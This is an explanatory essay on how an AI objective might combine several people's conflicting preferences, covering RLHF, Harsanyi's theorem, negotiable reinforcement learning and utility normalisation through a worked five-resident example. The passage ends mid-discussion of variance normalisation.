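# Combining conflicting preferences into one AI objective, and the problem of intense preferences

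## What it means to combine many people's preferences into one objective

Preference aggregation is the task of turning several people's preferences, which may conflict, into a single ranking, choice or objective. Elections do it with ballots, and a family planning a holiday does it by talking. Social choice theory, a field with roots in eighteenth-century France that economists revived in the twentieth century, studies the methods for doing this and their consequences. The same task arises for any artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues an objective on behalf of more than one person. Its stakeholders, the people or groups whose preferences the objective should reflect, will sometimes want incompatible things, and the objective then has to favour some of them over others.

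Proposals for future AI and the training of present systems both involve combining many people's preferences. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, and that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky earlier proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which a powerful AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Companies that train language models on human feedback have many annotators judge a model's outputs, then combine those judgements into one learned score.

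*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists four theses common in the field. One is that an AI system that answers to several people should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. But five people with five different rankings have no aggregate preference until someone picks a way to compute one.

### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most familiar case. Developers have a language model already trained on a large body of text produce different responses to the same prompt. Annotators compare two responses at a time and mark the one they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses, so that differences in score predict which response annotators chose. They then train the language model to write responses that score well, using the score in place of the annotators' judgments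 and adding a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

If annotators broadly agree and only make occasional mistakes, a single score is a sensible way to average out those mistakes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this method also treats real disagreement as noise around one common truth. They argue that fitting a reward model becomes a form of preference aggregation when annotators truly differ. The fitting procedure already contains an aggregation rule, so nobody has to choose one. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list decisions that developers make whether or not they notice: which people judge the outputs, what criteria they use, how to combine their judgements, and how far those judgements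 match their actual preferences.

In the standard procedure, an annotator records which of two responses she prefers, but not how strongly. To see what this leaves out, we need to define strength of preference.

### Utility, and how to measure the strength of a preference

A utility is a number that represents how much a person prefers an outcome, not how happy it would make them. For example, a person who prefers to spend a year nursing a dying parent gives that year a higher utility than the alternative, even if they expect to be miserable throughout.

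Utilities can carry ordinal or cardinal information. Ordinal information gives only the order of a person's preferences, so any numbers that preserve the order are equally valid, and arithmetic on them means little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two coin-toss gambles, one over outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other over outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers express only an order, the 5 could be replaced with a 10, and then the second gamble has the higher average, 5 against 3. Cardinal information adds the relative size of the gaps between outcomes. Preference strength, or intensity, is the size of the gap between one person's utilities for two outcomes.

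One way to get cardinal information would be to ask people to report their gaps directly, but it is hard to know what their answers mean. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used choices between gambles instead. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery ticket that gives her a trip to Cardiff with some probability and a trip to Amsterdam otherwise. We vary the chance of Cardiff until she no longer minds which she gets. Suppose that happens at three quarters. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, the ticket is worth ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75. Since she values Bangkok the same as the ticket, Bangkok's utility is also 0.75, and the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff. Another traveller might rank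 the cities the same way but swap Bangkok for a one-in-ten chance of Cardiff, which would show that her gaps are very different.

The method assumes that she values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its prizes, but a person who dislikes risk for its own sake may not. If the assumption holds, the method gives a usable measure of how strong one person's preferences are relative to each other. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) likewise describes human objectives as preferences among lotteries over complete futures.

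The method cannot give a common unit for comparing different people's utilities. The 0 for Amsterdam and the 1 for Cardiff were arbitrary. Setting them at 1 and 5 instead puts Bangkok at 4, and these numbers describe the traveller equally well. In general, one can multiply all of a person's utilities by any positive number and add any constant without changing any choice she would make between lotteries. A second traveller who also becomes indifferent at three quarters would therefore get the same numbers as the first, even though she may love Cardiff while he only dislikes it less than the other two cities. The method misses this difference because it doesn't affect which lotteries either of them would choose.

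Saying that one person's gap is larger than another's makes an interpersonal comparison, and economists have long distrusted such comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts that Kenneth Arrow, who shaped modern social choice theory, held that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. He therefore worked only with people's rankings of the options, and proved that with three or more options no procedure can meet all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. The procedure must accept any combination of individual rankings and produce a ranking without cycles. It must follow unanimous preferences and give nobody dictatorial power. Its ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

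Amartya Sen later extended the framework to cardinal utilities and found that they do not remove the impossibility by themselves. Information about the strength of preferences helps only if it can be compared between people. The lottery method measures how strong each person's preferences are, but it gives no way to compare them with another person's.

### Five residents and three options

An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes everyone's preferences and returns one ranking, choice or objective. The least controversial requirement for such a rule is that it never pass up a Pareto improvement, a move from one option to another that at least one person prefers and nobody opposes. Many real conflicts, including the following one, contain no such move.

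Five residents share an AI system that must choose one of three options, A, B or C, for all of them. The first four have identical preferences. For now, assume that all the numbers are on the same scale, so a gap of 1 means the same for every resident.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents 1 to 4, each | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Resident 5 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Total utility | 4 | 10 | 8.8 |
| Number of residents who rank it first | 4 | 1 | 0 |
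| Lowest utility of any resident | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Moving from A to B or from A to C pleases resident 5 and displeases the other four. Moving from B to C pleases those four and displeases resident 5. Every switch displeases someone, so the Pareto test can't rank any of the three options above another, and the system needs a rule that can weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

The utilitarian sum picks the outcome with the largest total of individual utilities, which is B, with 10 against 8.8 for C and 4 for A. Its best-known defence is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that derives a weighted sum from conditions on rational choice under risk. Majority vote picks A, the first choice of four residents out of five, and A also wins by four to one in a head-to-head vote against either rival. A third rule, maximin, picks the option that gives the worst-off person the highest utility.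 It picks C, which is nobody's favourite, because C leaves no one below 0.7, while resident 5 gets 0 under A and the other four get 0 under B. Maximin is a version of the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, although Rawls applied his principle to basic goods such as income and liberties, not to utility.

The sum and the majority vote are closely related, even though they can reach different verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey about choices between two options. A voter's stake is the gap between her utilities for the two options. If all stakes are equal, simple majority voting maximises total utility. If they differ, a vote weighted in proportion to stakes does. Between A and B, residents 1 to 4 have a stake of 1 each and resident 5 has a stake of 10, so the weighted vote goes ten to four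 for B. The sum and the majority vote disagree here only because the majority vote gives resident 5 one vote instead of ten.

The rules also require different information. Majority vote uses only each resident's ordering. The sum weighs resident 5's gain of 10 against four losses of 1, so the gaps must be comparable across residents. Residents' choices between lotteries would not establish that. They would show that resident 5 values C the same as a 60 per cent chance of B with A otherwise, and that each of the others values C the same as a 70 per cent chance of A with B otherwise, but not that resident 5's numbers should go up to 10. Dividing resident 5's three numbers by ten would fit the same lottery choices but reduce B's total from 10 to 1.

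Maximin instead requires utility levels to be comparable between people, so that one can say who is worse off. Adding 5 to each of resident 5's utilities again changes none of that resident's choices. Every total rises by 5, so B still has the highest sum. But the lowest utility is now 1 under A, 0 under B and 0.7 under C, so maximin switches from C to A.

Using only people's rankings, and ignoring how strong their preferences are, removes the need to compare strengths between people, but different rules can still produce different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods each pick a different winner from the same rankings. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, concludes from such cases that choosing the method is itself a value judgement.

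### Three questions

Russell has defended summing people's utilities, at least as a starting point. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reports his reply to the worry that an AI system would impose one set of values on everyone. Russell said that a simple utilitarian AI that maximises the sum of all people's utilities would already reflect their plurality, since an action that affects only one group would follow that group's preferences. Where groups conflict, he said, there must be trade-offs, whoever makes them. He then added a limit that the simple sum lacks. If someone's deeply held religious belief requires killing you, he said, your right to life trumps the belief every time, and this puts an upper bound on the weight such a belief can have.

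A plain sum has no such bound, so something other than the addition has to enforce it. In the table, B wins because resident 5's utility for it exceeds 8.8, the total for C. Adding a hundred more residents like the first four would reverse the result, but a large enough utility for resident 5 would reverse it back, however many residents are added.

Adding up preferences allows the strength of a preference to settle a conflict by itself, so resident 5 prevails over the objection of four neighbours. That looks odd, but majority vote looks just as odd if resident 5 stands to lose a home and the others a parking space, because it gives a preference of strength 10 the same weight as a preference of strength 1.

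Combining preferences requires deciding which ones should count at all. Resident 5 might want B so badly because of a medical need, or because B makes the neighbours' lives worse and resident 5 enjoys that. The numbers in the table would be the same in both cases, so a rule based only on those numbers must treat the two cases alike.

It may be unfair to let one person's strong preference outweigh everyone else's. Even if resident 5's preference is sincere and harmless, and the number 10 is accurate, the other four might still object that how they rank the options makes no difference to the outcome whenever a fifth person cares enough.

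## Adding up utilities: Harsanyi's theorem and the weights it leaves open

Resident 5 gets B because the system adds utilities. The four neighbours may fairly ask why it should do that instead of favouring the worst-off resident or choosing the option most residents prefer. The best answer comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), which derives the sum from premises about how to rank risky prospects, none of which involves adding utilities.

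### The theorem and a proof for two people

A prospect is a gamble over outcomes with stated probabilities. The theorem has three premises:

1. Each individual's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
2. Society's ranking of prospects satisfies them too.
3. If everyone finds one prospect at least as good as another, society ranks it at least as high. If someone also finds it better, society ranks it higher.

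It follows that there are positive weights w₁ to wₙ such that society ranks prospects by the weighted sum w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, where each U is the utility that the lottery method assigns to one person.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms. The first is that any two prospects are comparable, and the second is that the ranking contains no cycles. The third, independence, is that mixing the same chance of some third prospect into two others does not change which of them is better. The fourth, continuity, is that if one prospect is better than a second, which is better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and some other gamble between them is worse. Continuity rules out infinitely strong preferences. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks prospects by their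 probability-weighted average utility.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof uses two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. On each person's scale, a banana is worth 1 and a coconut 0. An apple is worth *a* to Ann, which means that she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise. A strawberry is worth *s* to Bob in the same sense. Society's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. We want to find *x*, the social value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

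Society could use a fair coin to hand out fruit in two ways. In the shared toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives each of them a coconut. In the opposed toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither cares which toss society uses, so by premise 3 the two tosses are equally good.

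The shared toss is worth ½*x*, because tails is worth 0. If the opposed toss lands heads, Bob has a coconut whatever happens to Ann, so society's ranking here must follow hers, and we can swap her apple for a chance *a* of a banana. Let *w* be the social value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Then heads is worth *aw*. Likewise, tails is worth *sv*, where *v* is the social value of a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann. Setting the values of the two tosses equal gives ½*x* = ½*aw* + ½*sv*, so *x* = *wa* + *vs*, a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's.

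Premise 1 gives us the numbers *a* and *s*. Premise 2 lets us value each toss at the average of its heads and tails outcomes. Premise 3 implies that the tosses are equally valuable and that social value depends on Ann's utility when only her fruit varies.

Critics of the premises can point to that equality, because the opposed toss always leaves one person with a coconut and the other without, while the shared toss treats them alike. Someone who minds unequal outcomes has a reason to prefer the shared toss even though Ann and Bob do not. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers therefore keep the unanimity premise for outcomes that are certain but drop it for gambles, and that others give up independence. Dropping unanimity for gambles has an obvious drawback, since society may then refuse a gamble that every member wants.

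In 1952, Marcus Fleming derived a sum without relying on preferences about risk. He showed that, given some technical conditions and at least three people, a sum follows if the ranking of two outcomes that differ only for two people never depends on how everyone else fares. His method takes a small gain for one person as the unit and counts how many equally valuable gains each outcome contains. Judging which gains are equally valuable requires comparing people, so the method assumes such comparisons from the start.

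### What the weights decide

Harsanyi's premises don't determine the weights *w* and *v*, which can be any two positive numbers that add up to 1. His 1955 version also allowed negative ones, because its unanimity premise covered only cases in which everyone is indifferent. Harsanyi noted in a footnote that ruling out negative weights requires a further postulate.

In the running example, if the first four residents each have a weight of 1 and resident 5 has a weight of w, then A scores 4, B scores 10w, and C scores 2.8 + 6w.

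| Weight on resident 5 | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | A |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | A and C tie |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 5.8 | C |
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | B and C tie |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 8.8 | B |

The system picks A when the weight is below 0.2, C when it is between 0.2 and 0.7, and B when it is above 0.7. So each option is best for some weights that the theorem allows, and a defender of A can accept every premise.

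The theorem also doesn't settle how much resident 5's intensity should count. If we divide resident 5's utilities by ten and multiply the weight by ten, every total stays the same, and the thresholds for the weight become 2 and 7 instead of 0.2 and 0.7. Under the theorem, then, there is no difference between the neighbours complaining that resident 5's preference is too strong and complaining that resident 5 counts for too much.

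Philosophers have disagreed about whether the theorem involves comparisons between people. John Broome thought it presupposes them, while Richard Jeffrey thought we can derive them from a social ranking everyone accepts as fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Jacob Nebel, who argued in 2022 that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them. The table supports Nebel's view. A ranking that favours C fits both a weight of 0.5 on resident 5's utilities as given and a weight of 5 on the same utilities divided by ten, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which description is right.

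### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. In it, an observer must rank the options while facing an equal chance of being each person affected, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If the observer's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, the observer ranks options by the average of everyone's utility. For the five residents, the averages are 0.8 for A, 2 for B and 1.76 for C, so the observer picks B.

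Economists call this argument the impartial-observer theorem. Its starting point is attractive because people often test whether a rule is fair by asking whether they would accept it without knowing which side they would be on. In *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, Mongin (2001) separates two steps in Harsanyi's reasoning, the first from impartiality to ignorance of who you will be and the second from ignorance to equal probabilities. Mongin finds the second step especially easy to criticise, because having no idea which possibility is true is not obviously the same as thinking them all equally likely. Rawls's parties also choose without knowing their place in society, but he refused to let them use probabilities and had them apply maximin, which picks C in the example.

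The observer also has to compare the strength of different people's preferences, which means putting resident 5's utilities and a neighbour's on one scale. Respect for each person's tastes settles how the observer ranks "being resident 5 under A" against "being resident 5 under B", but not how either compares with being a neighbour. An observer who thinks resident 5's improvement from A to B is ten times as large as a neighbour's improvement from B to A picks B. An observer who thinks it is only five times as large picks C, which totals 5.8 against 5 for B. They disagree even though both are impartial and assume an equal chance of being each person.

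Harsanyi believed that such disagreements came from ignorance. He argued that preferences have causes, so an observer who knew enough psychology could work out how satisfying any position would be for anyone. Mongin replies that two observers might know all the psychology and still differ. In his adaptation of a La Fontaine fable, a rich, anxious banker might prefer to be poor and cheerful, and a poor, cheerful shoemaker might prefer to be rich and anxious, although each knows exactly what the other's life is like. If observers can differ in this way, each has their own version of the utilitarian formula. Mongin's own reconstruction replaces equal chances with each observer's subjective probabilities. This fixes the weights less arbitrarily, but they are not equal.

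Another way to reach equal weights is to assume them more directly. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which an outcome becomes neither better nor worse if people trade levels of well-being. Swapping Ann's level with Bob's then leaves the total unchanged, so both must have the same utility function of well-being, apart from a constant that cancels out. This works only for someone who can already tell when Ann and Bob are equally well off.

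### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Amartya Sen objected in 1976 that even if we settled the weights, Harsanyi's sum might not be a sum of anything that matters morally. As Weymark recounts in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)* (2013), Sen argued that the utilities we get from choices between lotteries are not cardinal in the sense that comparisons of welfare require. Weymark formalised this argument in 1991. Lottery utilities are one way to represent a person's ranking of outcomes, convenient because they turn the value of a gamble into an average. But we could square them all, or take their square roots, and still represent the same ranking. The social ranking would also stay the same, but it would no longer take the form of a sum.

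Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which utility is the square root of well-being. In one outcome, two people have 5 units of well-being each. In the other, one person has 10 and the other has none. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, but total utility is about 4.5 in the equal outcome and about 3.2 in the unequal one, so a rule that adds utilities ranks the equal outcome higher. This rule is prioritarian, meaning that it gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, although its user may call it utilitarian.

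An AI system that adds preferences instead of welfare has the same problem. Resident 5's score for C is 6 out of 10 because resident 5 is indifferent between C and a 60 per cent chance of B. But resident 5 may care about C only four tenths as much as B, and rate it equal to that gamble out of dislike for gambling. If resident 5 has a weight of 0.5 and the system uses the score of 6, it picks C by 5.8 to 5. If it uses a score of 4, C's total falls to 4.8 and the system picks B.

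One reply is that the gap between utility and well-being disappears if a prospect is good for a person exactly in proportion to the well-being they can expect from it. Broome, who calls this claim Bernoulli's hypothesis, thinks it implausible at first sight, since it makes a fair double-or-quits bet on all of one's well-being just as good as not betting. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer it some indirect support. Harsanyi's premises and impartiality together require everyone to have the same attitude to risks with their well-being, and risk neutrality seems the least arbitrary one to choose.

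Broome and Hilary Greaves suggest that well-being may have no natural units, in which case the lottery method can't get them wrong. Similarly, calling one box "twice the size" of another could mean twice the height or twice the volume, and we have to pick a meaning. On this view, we may define equal differences in well-being as equal differences in lottery utility. This fairly answers Sen's charge, but it makes the link between Harsanyi's sum and welfare true by definition, and a critic with another measure in mind can still use it.

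Mongin instead treats intensity as a basic fact about preferences, alongside their order. Given suitable axioms linking intensity to choices under risk, only the lottery utilities remain, so the objection logically fails. I find this the most useful reply for the question of intense preferences because it makes the assumption explicit.

 Even then, Mongin notes, multiplying one person's utilities by a constant changes nothing that the axioms can detect, so the weights remain open.

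### Plural values and a shared decision

Russell defended the simple sum by arguing that it already respects plural values, since each group gets its way on decisions that affect only that group. In a passage of his book that Gardels quotes, he also imagines machines that learn a separate model of each person's preferences, so that the sum includes everyone's values.

He is right when the decisions can be made separately. Suppose 60 people want their medical records shared between hospitals by default and 40 want theirs kept private. Each of the 60 prefers sharing by a gap of 1, each of the 40 prefers privacy by a gap of 2, and nobody cares about other people's records. If the system can set a different default for each group, it maximises the sum by giving both groups what they want. It would do the same under any positive weights, so nobody has to compare the two groups' utilities.

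If the hospitals can run only one default, privacy wins by 80 to 60, and all 60 supporters of sharing lose. If the gap for the 40 were 1.4 instead of 2, sharing would win by 60 to 56. In either case, the system counts both groups' values but acts on only one group's. The choice depends on whether the gap is 1.4 or 2 on a common scale, which the lottery method cannot establish. Russell accepts that conflicts like this require trade-offs, but his point about plurality does not help us make them.

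### When the parties also disagree about the facts

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that fixed weights can fail when people's probabilities differ. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a robot that divides a cake. Alice and Bob each get utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green.

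Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Before they see the cake, Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan, so both prefer it to splitting the cake. But a robot with fixed weights on their utilities cannot follow this plan. If Alice's share of the weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Below one third Bob gets all of it, and above two thirds Alice does. At the exact thresholds the robot is indifferent between two divisions, but either Alice or Bob still expects no more than 20.

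To be Pareto-optimal in advance, the robot must multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to what the robot later observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, their weights end up in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3. If they made the same independent predictions about three cakes in a row and all three were red, the ratio would reach 729 to 1.

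The proof treats the robot as if it were unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one, Alice's beliefs are correct and only her utility matters. In the other, Bob's beliefs are correct and only his utility matters. The starting weights act as the probabilities of the two worlds, and the robot updates them by Bayes' rule after each observation. Seeing the colour of a cake can therefore change how much weight the robot gives each person's wishes. When Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

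Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested this on a simulated frozen lake, a small grid on which an agent moves towards a goal. The first party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The second wanted goal 2 and believed that each move fails with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeed, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. The first party had been certain of such a run, while the second had given it a probability of only about 17 per cent (0.8 to the eighth power). In a world where moves can fail, the agent's first move failed. The first party had believed this was impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once and stayed there.

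A party can come to dominate this way without having strong preferences. Suppose resident 5 starts with a weight of 0.1, where the system picks A. The system then observes two independent events, each of which resident 5 had given a probability of 0.9 and the neighbours 0.3. Each event triples resident 5's relative weight. After the first, the weight is 0.3 and the system picks C. After the second, it is 0.9 and the system picks B, although nobody's preferences have changed. Strong preferences can't protect a party that gave zero probability to something that happened, because its weight falls to zero and its utilities no longer count. Russell's lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI* list the shifting weights alongside Robert Nozick's utility monster, an imagined being that gains so much from every resource that maximizing the sum of utilities would give it everything.

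There are reasons to doubt that a shared system should work this way. The cake plan appeals to Alice and Bob only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the colour. If their utilities are on one scale, the plan produces a total of 30 whichever colour appears, while splitting would produce 40. One of the NIPS reviewers of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality here, since they often prefer a fairer outcome. Desai and colleagues note that the losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation. In the frozen-lake test, they estimated how much reward that party would expect at each step, and the estimate dropped sharply once the agent turned away from that party's goal.

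A designer could avoid the shift by having the system judge every party's interests with one set of beliefs. Alice and Bob would then split the cake and expect 20 each, although both would expect 27 under another plan. Critch worries that if shared systems miss such gains, parties may find sharing unattractive, build separate systems and compete.

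## Putting different people's preference strengths on one scale

Even if the system's designer settles which beliefs to use and gives all five residents equal weight, an instruction to balance their preferences by strength still has no definite meaning. Multiplying resident 1's utilities by 100, so that A is worth 100, C is worth 70 and B is worth 0, would not change any of resident 1's choices, including choices between lotteries. But it would change the totals to 103 for A, 78.1 for C and 10 for B, so the system would pick A instead of B.

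In the example, the missing information is a single number, k, which is the ratio of resident 5's gap between A and B to a neighbour's. As before, the system picks A if k is below 2, C if it is between 2 and 7, and B if it is above 7. The original table assumed that k was 10. The methods below are different ways of arriving at k.

### Loudness

The same freedom exists when an AI system serves only one party but is unsure what that party wants. *Loudness* (Fallenstein and Stiennon, 2014) describes a system with several hypotheses about the correct preferences, each with a probability and a utility function. If the system maximises expected utility across the hypotheses, doubling the utilities under one of them can change what it does, even though the preferences under that hypothesis stay the same.

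Fallenstein and Stiennon split each utility function into a version rescaled to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and the original distance between worst and best, which they call the scale. The expected utility of a plan is then the sum over hypotheses of probability × scale × rescaled utility, plus a constant that is the same for every plan. Probability and scale therefore affect the decision only through their product. A hypothesis's loudness is its product divided by the total for all hypotheses, so the loudnesses add up to 1.

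Suppose the system is 80 per cent sure that it should follow a neighbour's preferences and 20 per cent sure that it should follow resident 5's. Multiplying these probabilities by the preference strengths in the original table gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the loudnesses are 2/7 and 5/7, and the system picks B. It would act the same way if it rescaled both sets of utilities to run from 0 to 1 and was about 71 per cent sure that resident 5's were correct. So we can't tell from its choices whether it gives a high probability to a weak preference or a low probability to a strong one.

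The same algebra applies to several people if we replace probabilities with weights. With equal weights and the original utilities, resident 5 has a loudness of 10/14 and each neighbour has 1/14. Anyone who chooses the residents' utility functions also chooses these five numbers, whether or not they mean to.

Fallenstein and Stiennon point out that uncertainty about one party's preferences differs from conflict between people's interests. A system that is unsure what one party wants can ask questions and find out which hypothesis is right. When people's interests conflict, research can tell the system more about what resident 5 wants, but no amount of information would show which person is "right".

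### Judging by empathy

The oldest way to compare how strong different people's preferences are is to imagine being each person, as Harsanyi's impartial observer does. Economists call the observer's rankings extended preferences.

Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, illustrates the observer's task with a cricket enthusiast and a baseball fan who are going to a match together. The observer has to decide whether it would be worse to be the cricket enthusiast at a baseball game or the baseball fan at a cricket match, and knowing that each prefers their own sport doesn't help. Harsanyi's formula leaves the scale of each type of person's utilities open. Hammond shows that we can therefore make any one person a dictator over a finite set of options by making everyone else's utilities small enough.

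Hammond's remedy is to let the observer choose the chances of becoming each person instead of fixing them as equal. This extends the lottery method from one person to several. Suppose an observer thinks that being a neighbour under B is exactly as bad as being resident 5 under A. She can either be a neighbour under A for certain or take a gamble that makes her resident 5 under B if she wins and resident 5 under A if she loses. If she is indifferent when the chance of winning is one in ten, then k is 10 and the system should pick B.

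This gives *k* a clear meaning, but only for that observer. Another observer might be indifferent at one in five, which makes *k* equal to 5 and favours C. As in the example of the banker and the shoemaker, knowing more psychology may not remove such differences. Mongin thinks such knowledge could help observers agree on how far an outcome satisfies each person's preferences, but they could still disagree about whom they would rather be.

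Mongin finds it more promising to read these comparisons as claims about well-being, such as "resident 5 under B is better off than a neighbour under A". Well-being may be objective enough for informed observers to agree about it. However, comparing people's well-being would not measure the strength of their preferences, because people can strongly prefer something that makes them miserable, as the example of nursing a dying parent showed.

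### Range normalisation

Normalisation means rescaling each person's utilities by a fixed procedure before combining them. Nobody has to imagine being anyone else. The simplest version, range normalisation, sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1:

rescaled utility = (utility − lowest utility) ÷ (highest utility − lowest utility)

Resident 5's utilities for A, B and C become 0, 1 and 0.6. The neighbours' utilities already run from 0 to 1, so they stay the same. A now wins with 4, against 3.4 for C and 1 for B. Each resident has one fifth of the total loudness.

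Adding utilities after this rescaling is called relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The main change is to independence, the condition that society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. They drop the part that makes society's ranking insensitive to changes in intensity, because we can only tell how strongly someone prefers one option to another from how they compare both with other options. In the traveller's example, Bangkok's 0.75 came from comparing it with Cardiff and Amsterdam.

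Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They imagine a planner who shifts a small amount of probability from one person's worst option to that person's best, and ask how large an opposite shift for someone else would leave the planner indifferent. This exchange rate shows how much one person counts against another. Börgers and Choo assume that the planner respects unanimous preferences and then impose three more conditions:

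1. The exchange rate between two people depends only on their own preferences.
2. The rate stays the same if people change their minds only about redundant options, meaning those that everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the rest.
3. The planner treats everyone alike.

Together, these two conditions make every exchange rate one to one, which is relative utilitarianism. The first prevents the planner from giving someone extra weight for having unusual preferences, even to protect a minority. The second prevents the planner from reducing someone's weight for having bad taste. Anyone who wants either adjustment therefore has a reason to reject the derivation. Börgers and Choo present the conditions as a description of how a planner might choose, and don't claim that planners should follow them. Their proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as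 people. With five residents, it requires at least 31 options, so it doesn't cover a choice among three.

### How the list of options changes the answer

Range normalisation measures every preference against a person's best and worst options, so the weight of a preference depends on what else is on the list. Suppose we add an option D that is worth 100 to resident 5 and 0 to each neighbour. Resident 5's utilities become 0 for A, 0.1 for B, 0.06 for C and 1 for D. The gap between A and B now counts for a tenth of what it did, although resident 5 feels the same about both. A still wins with a total of 4, while C's total falls to 2.86.

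Adding an option that has no chance of winning can also change the winner. Suppose we add E instead of D, and E is worth −9 to each neighbour and 0 to resident 5. E is worse than A for four residents and no better for the fifth.

| | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each neighbour, original utilities | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | −9 |
| Each neighbour, rescaled | 1 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Resident 5, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
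| Total after rescaling | 4 | 4.6 | 4.48 | 0 |

Adding E to the list changes the system's choice from A to B. E is so much worse than B for the neighbours that their gap between A and B shrinks from 1 to 0.1. Whoever draws up the list can therefore influence the result by including a terrible option that nobody would choose. In an AI system, that option may just be one the software happened to generate.

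Other normalisations have this weakness too. According to the online post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any normalisation that respects Pareto improvements and avoids a dictator violates independence.

### Variance normalisation

Sen objected that setting everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1 is not the only procedure that looks fair. For example, we could set the worst at 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) reply in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that some of these procedures are fairer than others. Suppose one person likes nine options equally and hates the tenth, while another dislikes nine equally and loves the tenth. Their preferences are mirror images, so they should presumably have equal influence. But under Sen's alternative, the gap between best and worst options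 is 1/9 for the first person and 1 for the second.

Range normalisation passes this test, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it fails another. They mainly discuss how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct, a problem with the same mathematical form as combining several people's preferences. In their example, Sophie gives a 1 per cent chance to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong, and 99 per cent to a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Range normalisation treats the two theories' worst cases as equally bad, so a single lie under the first theory counts as much as ten billion lives of agony under the second. If a murderer comes to Sophie's door and she could save her family by lying, range normalisation therefore requires her to tell the truth.

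The problem with range normalisation is that it uses only each person's highest and lowest utilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how far a person's utilities for all the options spread around their average. To do this, we subtract each person's average utility from their utility for each option, then divide by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

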